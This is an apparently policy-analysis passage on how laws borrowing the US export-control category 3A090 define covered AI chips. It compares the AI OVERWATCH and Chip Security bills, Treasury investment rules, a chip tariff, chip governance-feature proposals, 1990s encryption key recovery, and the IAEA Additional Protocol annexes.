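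If the negotiators kept the June wording, the 2027 defence package defines "covered integrated circuit" twice, in different terms:

| | AI OVERWATCH Act | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090, 4A090 and similar products | Covered | Covered |
| Numbers independent of 3A090 | TPP, density and bandwidth | None |
| Central processors | Excluded | Excluded |
| Network switches | No exclusion | Excluded if they mainly route traffic |
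| Changes | BIS may change the numbers after a long freeze | The Commerce secretary must routinely modify the definition |

An H20 would certainly need a licence for China under the AI OVERWATCH Act. The same chip would need a security mechanism on its way to Malaysia only if officials thought it "substantially similar" to a chip in 3A090. Different duties can reasonably use different definitions, and a mandate might need a third. But using the same name for the first two invites needless errors, which drafters could avoid by calling one a "licensed chip" and the other a "tracked chip".

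The negotiators may have shortened the freeze in the final text. The June text freezes the performance numbers for 24 months after the strategy, but Eastland describes the AI OVERWATCH Act as blocking sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months.

### American investment in Chinese chip designers

Since 2 January 2025, Treasury has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology and AI. These outbound investment rules (31 CFR part 850) apply to American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States. They prohibit some investments and require investors to notify Treasury of others.

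An American generally may not invest in a Chinese company that designs a chip that "meets or exceeds the performance parameters" in 3A090.a. An American may generally invest in the designer of a slower chip, but must notify Treasury. Under this law, BIS's threshold separates a ban from a reporting duty, so setting it wrong does less harm than it would if chips below the line faced no rule.

President Biden ordered Treasury to create the programme in August 2023. His order called for a ban on investments in technologies that posed a "particularly acute" threat to national security, and for notification of investments where the threat was smaller. Export controls can stop an American company from shipping a chip or a design to China, but they do little to stop a venture capital fund from helping a Chinese designer hire engineers, find customers and raise more money. Treasury presented the programme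 as a complement to export controls, which explains why it drew the line for chip designers where export controls do.

The outbound investment rules refer to performance parameters rather than classification, so an investor can apply them to a chip that nobody has classified. If a Chinese company designs a chip with no American content and sells it only in China, nobody has had reason to find its ECCN, but the investor can still compare its planned TPP and density with the thresholds. A worldwide mandate would need the same approach for chips outside American jurisdiction.

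Borrowing only the performance parameters leaves out other parts of the entry. A chip factory's duty to presume that an unclassified chip belongs in 3A090.a is not a performance parameter, so it should not affect an investor. It is less clear whether the exemption for weaker chips not designed or marketed for data centres carries over. A Chinese gaming chip with a TPP of 2,000 and a density of 6 meets the numerical thresholds but falls outside 3A090.a because of that exemption. Treasury could have settled the question by copying the exemption or expressly rejecting it.

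Treasury's reference to BIS's list probably includes any later changes to it. Treasury cited the list's current location and gave no date, and fixing the reference to one version would make investors look up an old edition of another agency's rules. But Treasury did not write "as amended", so an investor facing a penalty after BIS changed the list could argue that the old version applies. If later changes do apply and BIS raised the main threshold, some banned investments would become notifiable the same day. If BIS lowered it, a fund that already owned part of a Chinese chip designer could find its next investment in that company banned.

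For chip factories, Treasury instead wrote the numbers into its own rules. It banned investment in companies that make DRAM, the main type of computer memory, with features of 18 nanometres or less (measured as half the distance between repeating lines). BIS's export rules used the same figure at the time. On 2 December 2024, a month before Treasury's rules took effect, BIS replaced it with tests based on the area of a memory cell and the amount of data stored per square millimetre. Treasury kept the old figure, so its DRAM test differed from BIS's from the first day. The regulation therefore contains both a reference that probably changes when BIS's rules do and a copied number that BIS no longer uses.

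Congress gave the programme a statutory basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025, part of the defence act that the president signed on 18 December 2025 (AI Law Wiki, *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*). The statute adds hypersonic weapons and high-performance computing to the covered technologies, and Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela under the Maduro government to the covered countries. Treasury has 450 days, until 13 March 2027, to write new rules, and the existing rules stay in force until it does. In the new rules, Treasury can revisit the reference to 3A090.a, and should at least say whether the reference follows later changes to that entry.

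The U.S. Senate's *To prohibit and require notifications with respect to certain investments* (2024), a forerunner from the previous Congress, shows how a legislature might supervise such a list. It would have required public comment on the rules and regular reports from Treasury on whether Congress should add or remove technologies. It would also have let a company ask Treasury in confidence whether a planned investment was covered. A hardware mandate could offer chip designers a similar service before they commit to a design.

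### A tariff drawn around two products

In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips and some products that contain them, under a law that allows tariffs on national-security grounds. It took effect on 15 January. The proclamation sets two bands, and a chip must be inside both limits of one of them:

- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with total memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s
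- a TPP between 20,000 and 21,100, with total memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s.

The table compares six data-centre chips with the bands, using the manufacturers' published speeds without sparsity. SXM is the version for large servers, and NVL is a slower plug-in card.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 SXM | about 15,830 | 3,350 | Outside: memory too slow |
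| Nvidia H200 SXM | about 15,830 | 4,800 | Inside the lower band |
| Nvidia H200 NVL | about 13,370 | 4,800 | Outside: processing too slow |
| AMD MI300X | about 20,920 | 5,300 | Outside: memory too slow |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,920 | 6,000 | Inside the upper band |
| Nvidia B300 | about 54,000 | 8,000 | Outside: too fast |

The bands were almost certainly drawn around the H200 and the MI325X. The middle of the lower TPP band is 15,750, within 1 per cent of the H200's score, and the MI325X's memory bandwidth is exactly in the middle of its range. BIS's January licensing policy for China also centres on these two chips.

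The tariff was a way to collect a share of those sales. According to Roll Call, Trump had said before the House committee's vote that China could buy H200s and that 25 per cent would go to the United States. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but most of these chips come from Taiwanese factories, and BIS's policy applies only to chips exported from the United States. Chips sold to China under that policy therefore enter the United States first, where customs can tax them as imports. The proclamation exempts chips imported for American data centres, research, repairs and several other domestic uses, so the tariff falls mainly on chips passing through the country.

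On their own, bands this narrow would be easy to avoid. A manufacturer could leave the lower band by slowing the H200's memory by 7 per cent. But the new version would not qualify for review as an export to China, because BIS's licensing policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States in January 2026. The H200 NVL was already on sale then, and on Nvidia's figures it seems to fall outside the tariff while still qualifying for review.

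The tariff's bands show the risk of using the same unit in a hardware mandate without a general reason for the thresholds. Customs officers can apply the bands easily because they know which products to expect. But a duty to install location verification would make little sense if it covered the H200 and not the H100, which does arithmetic at the same speed, or the much faster B300.

### If BIS revises 3A090

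BIS's November 2026 rule changed licence requirements and tightened the presumption about unclassified chips but kept the thresholds, so it is only a mild test of how changes to export controls affect these laws. It did not change the investment ban or the tariff, because both depend on a chip's actual performance. If the AI OVERWATCH Act had been in force, it might have come to cover a small designer's chip whose factory could no longer rebut the presumption and classified it under 3A090.a.

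A change to the thresholds would separate the laws more clearly:

| Law or bill | BIS raises the 3A090.a thresholds | BIS lowers the 3A090.a thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Released chips stay covered | Added chips probably become covered, but not restricted |
| GAIN AI Act | Released chips stay covered | Added chips probably become covered |
| Outbound investment ban | Probably narrows | Probably widens |
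| January 2026 tariff | No change | No change |

None of the four would change if BIS changed only the countries for which a chip needs a licence. Their drafters avoided relying on this, the most volatile part of export control, but the rules on foreign investment in American companies do rely on it. The tariff depends least on BIS, but it is not necessarily stable, because the president can redraw its bands by proclamation.

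### How soon a fixed threshold covers ordinary chips

A number that BIS cannot change still covers more products each year, because manufacturers keep making faster chips. If a product's TPP doubles every D years, the time until it reaches a threshold is:

years = D × log₂(threshold ÷ current TPP)

Marius Hobbhahn, Lennart Heim and Gökçe Aydos found in *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (Epoch AI, 2023) that arithmetic speed in a given number format doubled every 2.3 years across 47 AI accelerators released between 2010 and 2023. TPP can rise faster because manufacturers also add hardware for shorter number formats. From the A100 in 2020 to the B300 in 2025, TPP doubled about every year and a half.

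Consumer products have recently improved more slowly. Nvidia's RTX 3080 graphics card of 2020 has a TPP of about 1,900, and the RTX 5080 of 2025 has about 3,600, which implies a doubling time of 4.7 years. The table uses doubling times of 2.3 and 4.7 years to estimate when successors to three ordinary products would reach a TPP of 4,800, the main threshold in 3A090.a and the AI OVERWATCH Act.

| Starting product | TPP | Reaches 4,800 if TPP doubles every 2.3 years | Reaches 4,800 if TPP doubles every 4.7 years |
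|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080 graphics card (2025) | about 3,600 | Early 2026 | Early 2027 |
| RTX 5070 graphics card (2025) | about 1,980 | Early 2028 | Early 2031 |
| AI processor in a laptop (2024) | about 360 | Early 2033 | 2042 |

Companies release graphics cards in generations a couple of years apart, so a product may cross the 4,800 line later than the trend implies. The most expensive gaming cards crossed it in 2022, but the RTX 5070, which launched at $549, better represents ordinary cards. A mandate that copied the 4,800 figure today, without an exemption for consumer products, would probably cover cards of that class within about five years. A successor to the RTX 5090, which has a TPP of about 6,700, would reach the higher limit of 21,000 between late 2028 and late 2032.

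Bandwidth thresholds can age even less predictably. The Epoch study found that memory bandwidth doubled about every four years. At that rate, AMD's server processors, which had about 614 GB/s in 2024, would have reached the bills' limit of 1,400 GB/s in 2029. But AMD announced Venice, which would exceed that limit, for 2026.

Both Banks bills exempt chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, which keeps most consumer products out. The exemption does not cover ordinary data-centre chips. A new accelerator for a university or hospital may soon exceed every threshold that BIS wrote for the most powerful chips of 2023, and its owner would then have the same duties as a company with 100,000 such chips.

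There is still a case for keeping the performance threshold fixed. An A100 can do as much arithmetic as it could in 2020, and better training methods let its owner do more with it. If a chip was dangerous enough to need a governance feature then, it does not become safe because faster chips exist. However, the number of owners and the cost of supervising them do change. The argument therefore supports a fixed threshold for a cheap feature that manufacturers build into every chip, but it is weaker for usage reporting, where a regulator must deal with each operator.

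The Banks bills are poor models for handling this problem. The GAIN AI Act would not have let BIS raise any of its performance numbers. The AI OVERWATCH Act would cover a chip that meets either the bill's own threshold or 3A090, so raising the threshold would release a chip only if BIS also removed it from 3A090. A mandate could instead copy only the numbers, fix the formula for measuring chips against them, and require a domestic agency to review the threshold every two years after public comment. At the growth rate in the Epoch study, chips would become about 80 per cent faster between reviews.

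## Easier export in return for built-in features: encryption in the 1990s and AI chip proposals

A government can encourage manufacturers to build a feature into commercial products by restricting exports of products without it and making it easier to export products that have it. The United States tried this with encryption in the 1990s, and since 2023 BIS and several research groups have considered a similar approach for AI chips in 3A090. This approach doesn't require a hardware mandate, but it can undermine one, because if installing a feature takes a chip out of the export-control category, any other law that uses the category may stop covering the chip too.

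### Key recovery and the rule of December 1996

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), has 65,536 times as many.

Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled most encryption products as munitions. Officials feared that criminals and foreign governments would use strong encryption to hide their communications, so companies could generally export mass-market software without a munitions licence only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. On 30 December 1996, the department's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) moved all encryption to the Commerce Control List, except products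 designed or adapted for military use.

The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), as BIS was then called, published the new export terms the same day in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). The rule required a licence to export the transferred products anywhere except Canada, but offered easier terms for some of them. The best terms went to products with key recovery, a feature that let officials with legal authority read encrypted data "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user". Typically a third party, the key recovery agent, held the key or the information needed to reconstruct it.

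| Product | What the exporter had to do | What the exporter received |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | Pass a one-time review, which could take seven days | The same treatment as other mass-market software |
| Products with key recovery | Pass a one-time review and name an agent acceptable to BXA | A licence exception for all but seven countries |
| Products with keys of up to 56 bits and no key recovery | Pass a one-time review and submit a plan for key recovery products | The same exception until 31 December 1998, renewable every six months |
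| Other encryption products | Apply for a licence | Case-by-case review |

BXA let companies export 56-bit products before they had built key recovery, provided they promised to develop or sell key recovery products during the next two years. It assessed each company's plan by the scale of its research, its marketing and how soon it would identify a key recovery agent. If a company missed the milestones in its plan, BXA could refuse to renew its licence exception. After the two years, companies could still support their 56-bit customers and, with a licence, sell them more copies in proportion to what they already had.

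Companies knew the main terms in advance because the administration had announced its plan on 1 October 1996 and the president had set out the initiative in a memorandum of 15 November. GAO, Congress's audit office, received the detailed rule on 24 December, six days before it took effect, according to GAO's report *Department of Commerce, Bureau of Export Administration*. BXA accepted comments until 13 February 1997, when the rule was already in force.

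### Export limits in products sold at home

American law did not limit the strength of encryption that people could sell or use inside the United States. Export limits still affected domestic products, because software companies had good reason to sell one version everywhere. A second version needed its own testing and support, and the company had to keep the stronger one from reaching foreign customers. Buyers also needed compatible products, so a bank with offices in Chicago and Frankfurt could protect messages between them only as strongly as the export version used in Frankfurt allowed.

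Some companies did maintain two versions. Netscape offered its web browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and 40-bit keys to everyone else, but many Americans used the weaker version because it was easier to get. The export limit therefore affected the domestic market even when a company paid for a separate domestic version.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, examined the controls in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, a two-year study published a few months before the new rule. Tech Monitor reported that the council found the controls were damaging the American information technology industry and that the government should relax them as quickly as possible. According to Reason's *Confronting a Crisis*, the panel of 20 academics, lawyers and computer entrepreneurs found arms-control law "not adequate to support the information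 security requirements of an information society". These findings support the view that the controls harmed more than foreign sales, though they do not measure how many domestic products followed the export limit.

A chip designer has even more reason to keep a single design. A second version of a leading chip would need its own manufacturing masks and months of testing, so the designer would probably build the feature's circuitry into every chip and activate it through firmware where a rule required it. Nvidia did something comparable with the A800, which used the A100's silicon with a slower link. An export incentive could therefore put the necessary hardware into American data centres without any domestic law, but operators would not be required to switch the feature on.

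Supporters of key recovery faced the same limit. In September 1997 the House intelligence committee approved a version of an encryption bill that would have required access for the authorities in products sold in the United States as well as in exports. Congress never passed it.

### Why the government gave up key recovery

In September 1998, the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) began to drop key recovery as a condition for easier export. BXA's *Encryption Items* (1998) eased exports to banks of general-purpose encryption without key recovery, regardless of key length. Banks were probably an easy place to start, because they already kept records that authorities could demand.

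In December 1998, when the two-year relief for 56-bit products was due to expire, the Bureau of Export Administration extended similar treatment to other customers, including insurers, health companies and foreign subsidiaries of American firms. The January 2000 rule (Federal Register, 2000) then allowed companies to export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, without promising key recovery.

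Foreign competition is the cause most visible in the rules themselves. In 1996 BXA exempted encryption from the procedures that let an exporter challenge a control by showing that comparable foreign products were available, because the president had determined that American exports could harm national security even when comparable products were available abroad. By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. BXA introduced the 2000 rule by promising American companies "new opportunities to sell their products in the global marketplace". The rule also freed 64-bit mass-market products, in line with changes agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls.

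In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists warned that a system for storing or recovering keys would create new targets for attackers, and that nobody had operated one on the scale the government wanted. Companies had promised key recovery in exchange for permission to export products with 56-bit encryption. That permission became less valuable as 56-bit encryption became easier to break, and careful customers would soon consider such products inadequate. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, demonstrated a machine costing less than $250,000 that could find a 56-bit key in under three days.

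The politics had also changed. More than half the members of the House co-sponsored a 1999 bill to relax the controls. In May of that year, a federal appeals panel ruled that the restrictions on encryption source code violated free speech, though the court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case. In September 1999, the administration announced the policy behind the 2000 rule.

Politics and competition are difficult to separate here because companies that feared losing foreign sales lobbied for the bill. The security objections seem to explain why customers did not want key recovery better than why the reversal happened when it did, since critics had raised similar objections to earlier government schemes.

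Some of these causes would affect AI chips more than others. A small team in almost any country could write encryption software, whereas only a few companies can manufacture a leading AI chip. A foreign competitor would therefore need much longer to exploit an unpopular American feature. The security objections apply in part. Most chip proposals do not give officials access to users' data, but some would let a manufacturer or regulator disable a customer's chip, and a foreign government may dislike that just as much.

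### BIS's question and RAND's answer

The idea of exempting chips that contain a governance feature came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). When BIS revised 3A090 in October 2023, it used *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) to ask for technical solutions that would stop buyers from combining large numbers of chips to train powerful AI models. Chips with such a solution "could then be exempted from these ECCNs", meaning 3A090 and 4A090. BIS also asked how soon manufacturers could sell such products, what they would cost and who would buy them.

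BIS gave the example of a closed set of up to 256 AI chips. The chips could exchange data quickly with one another, but traffic between the set and other equipment could not exceed 1 GB/s in at least one direction. A university or hospital could still train small and medium-sized models on the set, but a company could not easily join several sets to train a very large one.

A rough calculation shows how much such a limit would leave. A set of 256 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed performs about 1.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, would take:

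10²⁵ ÷ (256 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 99 million seconds, or about three years

Faster chips would shorten this, so a limit on the number of chips, unlike a performance threshold, loosens over time unless BIS lowers it.

Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, took up BIS's question in a January 2024 working paper. As its subtitle indicates, the team looked for technical ways to exempt chips from 3A090 and 4A090. Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* reproduces an abstract in which the team describes two mechanisms for limiting how buyers use American-designed chips. One, the fixed set, serves the purpose in BIS's example.

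The other is offline licensing, which requires a chip to have a time-limited licence to operate. It is meant to make a smuggled or stolen chip less useful, because its holder would eventually need to renew the licence. The fixed set instead limits a lawful buyer who wants to build something larger than the exporter agreed to.

RAND's paper was an early study of what such mechanisms might do and what protection they would need. Three months later, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposed a simpler form of offline licensing. It estimated that existing chips could support this within a year through a firmware update, if they already had certain common security features.

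Kulp and others described a broader use for the idea in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). The paper still recommends considering licences for chips sent to countries with a high risk of theft or smuggling, but it also presents the mechanisms as a way to monitor and control AI development wherever national regulation or a company's own policy authorises this. Once the mechanisms have a domestic use, a regulator has reason to keep track of chips that contain them, even if BIS is no longer concerned about exporting those chips.

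### Export access as a reward

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an early proposal, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), in the same month as RAND. The paper calls for a security module on all high-performance data-centre AI chips. The module would check that a chip had approved, up-to-date firmware and, where required, a valid operating licence. It could also help a user prove facts about a computation, such as its size, without revealing the data. CNAS says none of this requires back doors or secret monitoring, which distinguishes its proposal from key recovery.

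CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to make the module secure enough. To encourage this work, it proposed "advance export market commitments", in which the Commerce Department would promise better access to foreign markets for chips with specified security features. The department could promise not to extend controls to new countries, to stop presuming denial of license applications for lower-risk customers in China, or to replace broad controls with narrower ones on particular users and uses.

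The CNAS plan reverses the order that BXA used for 56-bit encryption. BXA let companies export first and build the feature later, so it depended on them to keep their promises. Under the CNAS plan, a chip designer would invest first and depend on the government to keep its promise about export rules. A designer might reasonably doubt a promise that had to last four years, since BIS can change its licence requirements very quickly.

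CNAS (2024) returned to the subject in December and recommended conditional export licensing, under which a chip's export terms would depend on its security features. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, proposed a specific version in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025). He started from the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, which let companies in many countries each receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence. His proposal would have cut this limit to 3,200,000 TPP (about 200 H100s) for companies in countries with a higher risk of smuggling, but kept the higher limit for chips that BIS had certified as "High Security".

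To qualify, a chip would have needed protection against tampering and at least one of two other features: a way to verify regularly that it had not moved to a prohibited country, or a way to make it less useful for prohibited activities. BIS would have accepted applications based on location verification after 60 days and those based on limiting prohibited uses after ten months. It would have certified each model once instead of reviewing every shipment, and could have withdrawn the certificate if the protection failed.

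Burga preferred an incentive to a mandate because requiring features before they are commercially ready could force manufacturers to install poor ones or raise their costs too far. He considers a mandate reasonable for location verification based on response times, because advanced chips already have the functions it needs, but some other mechanisms could require years of research.

He cites a more successful precedent than key recovery. In 2016 BIS relaxed export restrictions on sensitive technical data if companies protected it with sufficiently strong encryption. The State Department later adopted a similar rule for military data, and the large American cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard. Customers wanted the encryption anyway because it protected their information. Location verification may appeal to buyers worried about theft, but few customers would choose a chip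 that someone else can switch off.

Burga's plan depended on the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025 and has since largely removed. His idea could still apply to the five countries where BIS added a licence requirement in November 2026, since all but Brazil were on his list. But BIS's exemption for those countries currently depends on whether a company is headquartered in the United States or has an American parent, regardless of its chips' security features.

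In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming denial of license applications to export H200-class chips to China. This was close to one of the rewards CNAS had suggested for built-in security features, but the bureau did not ask for such a feature in return. The change would have helped a designer that had spent two years developing a security module in the hope of this reward no more than a competitor that had not.

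Lennart Heim, one of the RAND authors, has since argued with Janet Egan of CNAS that the United States should rent AI chips to Chinese customers instead of selling them. According to CNAS's summary, they argue that outright sales reduce the American lead in AI for little benefit. Burga likewise opposed using security features to justify exports to China or Russia, because a determined government might get around them. He would have used the incentive only for allied and neutral countries.

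### What happens when the feature changes the category

In 2023, BIS suggested exempting chips from category 3A090 itself, which creates a problem for a mandate that relies on that category. Suppose a law requires companies to equip chips "classified under 3A090" with location verification, keep it working, and report the chips' locations every year. Now suppose a manufacturer sells its chips in fixed sets, and BIS exempts them because they are hard to use for training the largest models. The law would no longer require location verification or annual reports for these chips, even though they are as fast as before.

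The conflict is less obvious if BIS's exemption and the mandate require the same feature, such as location verification. A chip with that feature falls outside 3A090, but it already has what the mandate requires manufacturers to install. However, because the mandate no longer covers the chip, its operator doesn't have to keep the feature switched on, install security updates or report. If the operator then disables the feature, the chip arguably belongs in 3A090 again, but a US operator that never exports the chip may have no reason to reclassify it.

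An exemption could also weaken American control over a feature that depends on renewal, such as offline licensing. A renewal key has the same classification as its chip, so BIS can restrict the next key sent abroad as long as the chip is in 3A090. If installing offline licensing took the chip out of 3A090, its keys would no longer be in 3A090 either, and the government would lose one of its ways to use the mechanism that justified the exemption.

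The largest problem would arise if a mandate succeeded, because every advanced American chip would then contain the exempting feature and qualify for the exemption. Few or no American chips would remain in 3A090, and its licence requirement for China would no longer apply to the exempted chips. The category describes a product, so an exempted chip falls outside it whether the chip is shipped to Malaysia or to China. To restore that requirement, BIS would have to write a new control or withdraw the exemption.

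In the 1990s the government used both methods. The State Department could move products with key escrow, in which a third party stores the keys, from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List case by case (Federal Register, 1996). A law that covered "encryption on the Munitions List" would therefore have stopped covering such a product after the transfer.

Later that month, the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) instead offered a licence exception to products with key recovery and left them in entries 5A002 and 5D002. A domestic law that named those entries would still have covered the products. BXA could also withhold the exception for exports to seven countries and make it depend on the key recovery agent's continued compliance. Burga's certificate and CNAS's export commitments would similarly change the terms for exporting a chip without having to remove it from its category.

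The table shows what happens to a chip with a TPP of 15,000 under three ways of defining a mandate's coverage. The third uses Singapore as an example of a country for which the chip would normally need a licence.

| Chip | "Classified under 3A090" | "Meets the performance thresholds of 3A090.a" | "Needs a licence for Singapore" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No governance feature | Covered | Covered | Covered |
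| Has the feature, and BIS removes it from 3A090 | Not covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Has the feature and qualifies for a licence exception | Covered | Covered | Unclear unless the law says whether exceptions count |

### Wording that keeps exempted chips within a mandate

A legislature can avoid the conflict by making coverage depend on a chip's performance, as Treasury does for investments in Chinese chip designers. It should also state that a governance feature does not affect coverage. Otherwise a company could argue that BIS's exemption is part of the performance test. A definition could read:

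> "Covered chip" means an integrated circuit that meets the performance thresholds of 3A090.a as in effect on 1 January 2027, measured with all its functions unlocked, even if BIS has excluded it from that category because of a security or governance feature.

The words about unlocked functions matter because some mechanisms limit a chip's performance. A designer could sell a chip that runs at a TPP of 4,700 until the buyer enters a key and at 15,000 afterwards. Without those words, the designer might claim that only the lower figure counts. The drafter would still need to copy BIS's rules for measuring TPP and decide whether to include the exemption for weaker chips that are not for data centres.

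A legislature that prefers a live reference can cover any chip that is classified under 3A090 "or would be, but for an exclusion that depends on a security or governance feature". Its law would then follow BIS's changes to the thresholds but ignore exemptions based on these features. The regulator would have to tell threshold changes from feature exemptions. If BIS removed a group of chips partly because they were old and partly because they had a security module, a company could dispute which reason applied. A published list of chips that remain covered would settle most such disputes.

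Congress could also prevent the conflict by directing BIS to reward governance features only through licence exceptions or easier licence review. A foreign parliament that borrowed 3A090 could not instruct BIS this way, so it would need protective wording in its own law. A treaty whose members adopt the American category would also need such wording.

One certificate could serve both laws even if their definitions differ. A domestic regulator could test a chip model's location verification, and BIS could accept the result when deciding whether the model qualifies for easier export. If the regulator later found that the feature no longer worked, BIS could end the easier terms for future shipments. The mandate would still cover chips already in American data centres, and their operators would have to install a repair if one existed.

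## Nuclear safeguards: a worldwide duty built on an export list

A worldwide hardware mandate would have to define covered chips in a way that many governments could accept. In the 1990s, diplomats who wanted countries to report on specialised nuclear equipment faced a similar problem, and they solved it by copying an export-control list. By May 2023, 135 countries without nuclear weapons had ratified agreements that contain the copy, according to the Hiroshima Report's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). The governments that wrote the original list have kept amending it, but the copy still describes the equipment of the mid-1990s.

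### How an export triggers inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its checks, called safeguards, include inspections and audits of each country's stocks. If a country has no nuclear weapons, members of the 1970 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) may supply it with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce plutonium or enriched uranium only if the material is under safeguards.

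The treaty does not list this equipment. In 1971 a group of exporting countries, later called the Zangger Committee, began to work out what the clause covered, and in 1974 it published a list. Exporters had to obtain an assurance of safeguards before sending a listed item to a country without nuclear weapons. The list became known as the Trigger List because exporting an item on it triggered this requirement. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a second group of exporting governments, agreed on stricter guidelines in 1977, which the IAEA published the next year (VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*). The NSG's trigger list is slightly longer than the Zangger Committee's and includes equipment for converting natural uranium.

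The trigger lists were closer in purpose to a governance duty than 3A090 is, because nuclear suppliers used them to decide which sales required the buyer to accept inspection. Suppliers could still refuse a sale, but they designed the lists to support the IAEA's work.

However, exporters did not have to tell the IAEA what they had sold. In the early 1990s, the Agency's investigators found that Iraq had relied on imported equipment and materials for a secret weapons programme. The Agency's staff then proposed that all countries report their nuclear exports.

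### The Board turns down a live reference

In February 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states, approved a voluntary reporting scheme because it was not ready to make reporting compulsory. Goodman and Stern (2023), in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, trace how the scheme got its list. The staff envisaged that countries would use the NSG's list "as amended from time to time", which would have updated the scheme whenever the NSG changed its list. The Board accepted the list "as a practical measure and for reasons of convenience only" and required its own approval for any change, so the NSG's amendments would not apply automatically.

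At first the Board kept up with the NSG. In December 1994 it adopted a change that the NSG had made in April, about eight months earlier. In March 1996 it adopted a new specification for nuclear-grade graphite from the NSG's October 1995 edition, a delay of about five months.

On 15 May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, document INFCIRC/540 (Disarmament Diplomacy's *New IAEA Safeguards Protocol* (1997)). It is a template for an agreement between one country and the IAEA. No country has to sign an additional protocol, but a country that brings one into force must report the items and activities listed in the protocol's two annexes. The negotiators took Annex II, the list of equipment, from the voluntary scheme.

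The protocol's negotiators spent little time on the export list. Mayhew (2023) recounts in *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* that an IAEA director told them he could not imagine a list that more experts had discussed in greater detail. A German delegate added that the Board would not want anyone to spend years going over it again.

Specialists disagree about which edition the negotiators copied. Goodman and Stern date it to April 1994, while *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes* (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023) gives October 1995. Annex II seems to combine the two editions, because the Board's 1996 update added the new graphite specification to a list that otherwise dated from 1994.

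### A centrifuge rotor tube in both annexes

The annexes create different duties:

| | Annex I | Annex II |
|---|---|---|
| What it lists | 15 activities, mostly manufacturing | Equipment and non-nuclear materials |
| What the country reports | The scale of operations at each location | What it exported, how much, when, and where the buyer will use it |
| How often | Every year | Every quarter, and imports when the IAEA asks |
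| Where the list came from | Negotiated for the Protocol | The NSG's trigger list |

Centrifuge rotor tubes appear in both. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it, as a gas, in a thin-walled tube whose surface moves at around 300 metres per second or more. The text of the annexes in *List of Activities Referred to in Article 2.a.(iv) of the Protocol* (1998) defines a rotor tube by its purpose and physical properties:

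- someone has especially designed or prepared it for use in a gas centrifuge
- its wall is at most 12 mm thick
- its diameter is between 75 and 400 mm
- it consists of a strong, light material, such as an aluminium alloy with a tensile strength of at least 460 million newtons per square metre.

Suppose a factory makes 1,000 rotor tubes a year, sending 700 to an enrichment plant in its own country and exporting 300. The government declares the factory and its scale of operations to the IAEA once a year under Annex I. It reports the 300 exported tubes under Annex II, after the quarter in which they left. The IAEA can ask the importing country to confirm the delivery and then compare the two accounts. Nobody files an export report for the other 700, but the IAEA knows the factory exists and can ask to visit it if the figures are inconsistent.

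Annex I defines a rotor tube by referring to entry 5.1.1(b) of Annex II, and ten of its other entries refer to Annex II in the same way. The negotiators thus used descriptions from an export list for a duty on domestic factories. A hardware mandate that borrowed 3A090 would do something close to this.

But they applied the domestic duty to only part of the export list. They argued at length over which activities to include in Annex I, dropped proposals to cover the production of tritium and several other materials, and added three activities related to reprocessing spent fuel. A country must report exports of reactor coolant pumps under Annex II, for example, but does not have to declare the factory that makes them under Annex I. A chip mandate could likewise borrow BIS's product descriptions and decide separately which of those products need a governance feature.

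The negotiators also had to deal with wording that made sense only for exports. Annex II covers nuclear-grade graphite only if a country sends more than 30 tonnes to one recipient country within 12 months. In Annex I, which covers factories, they kept the purity and density figures but dropped the minimum amount. They were less careful with zirconium tubes, which hold reactor fuel. Annex I refers to their Annex II entry, which applies only above 500 kg in 12 months, so it is unclear whether a country must declare a factory that makes 400 kg a year.

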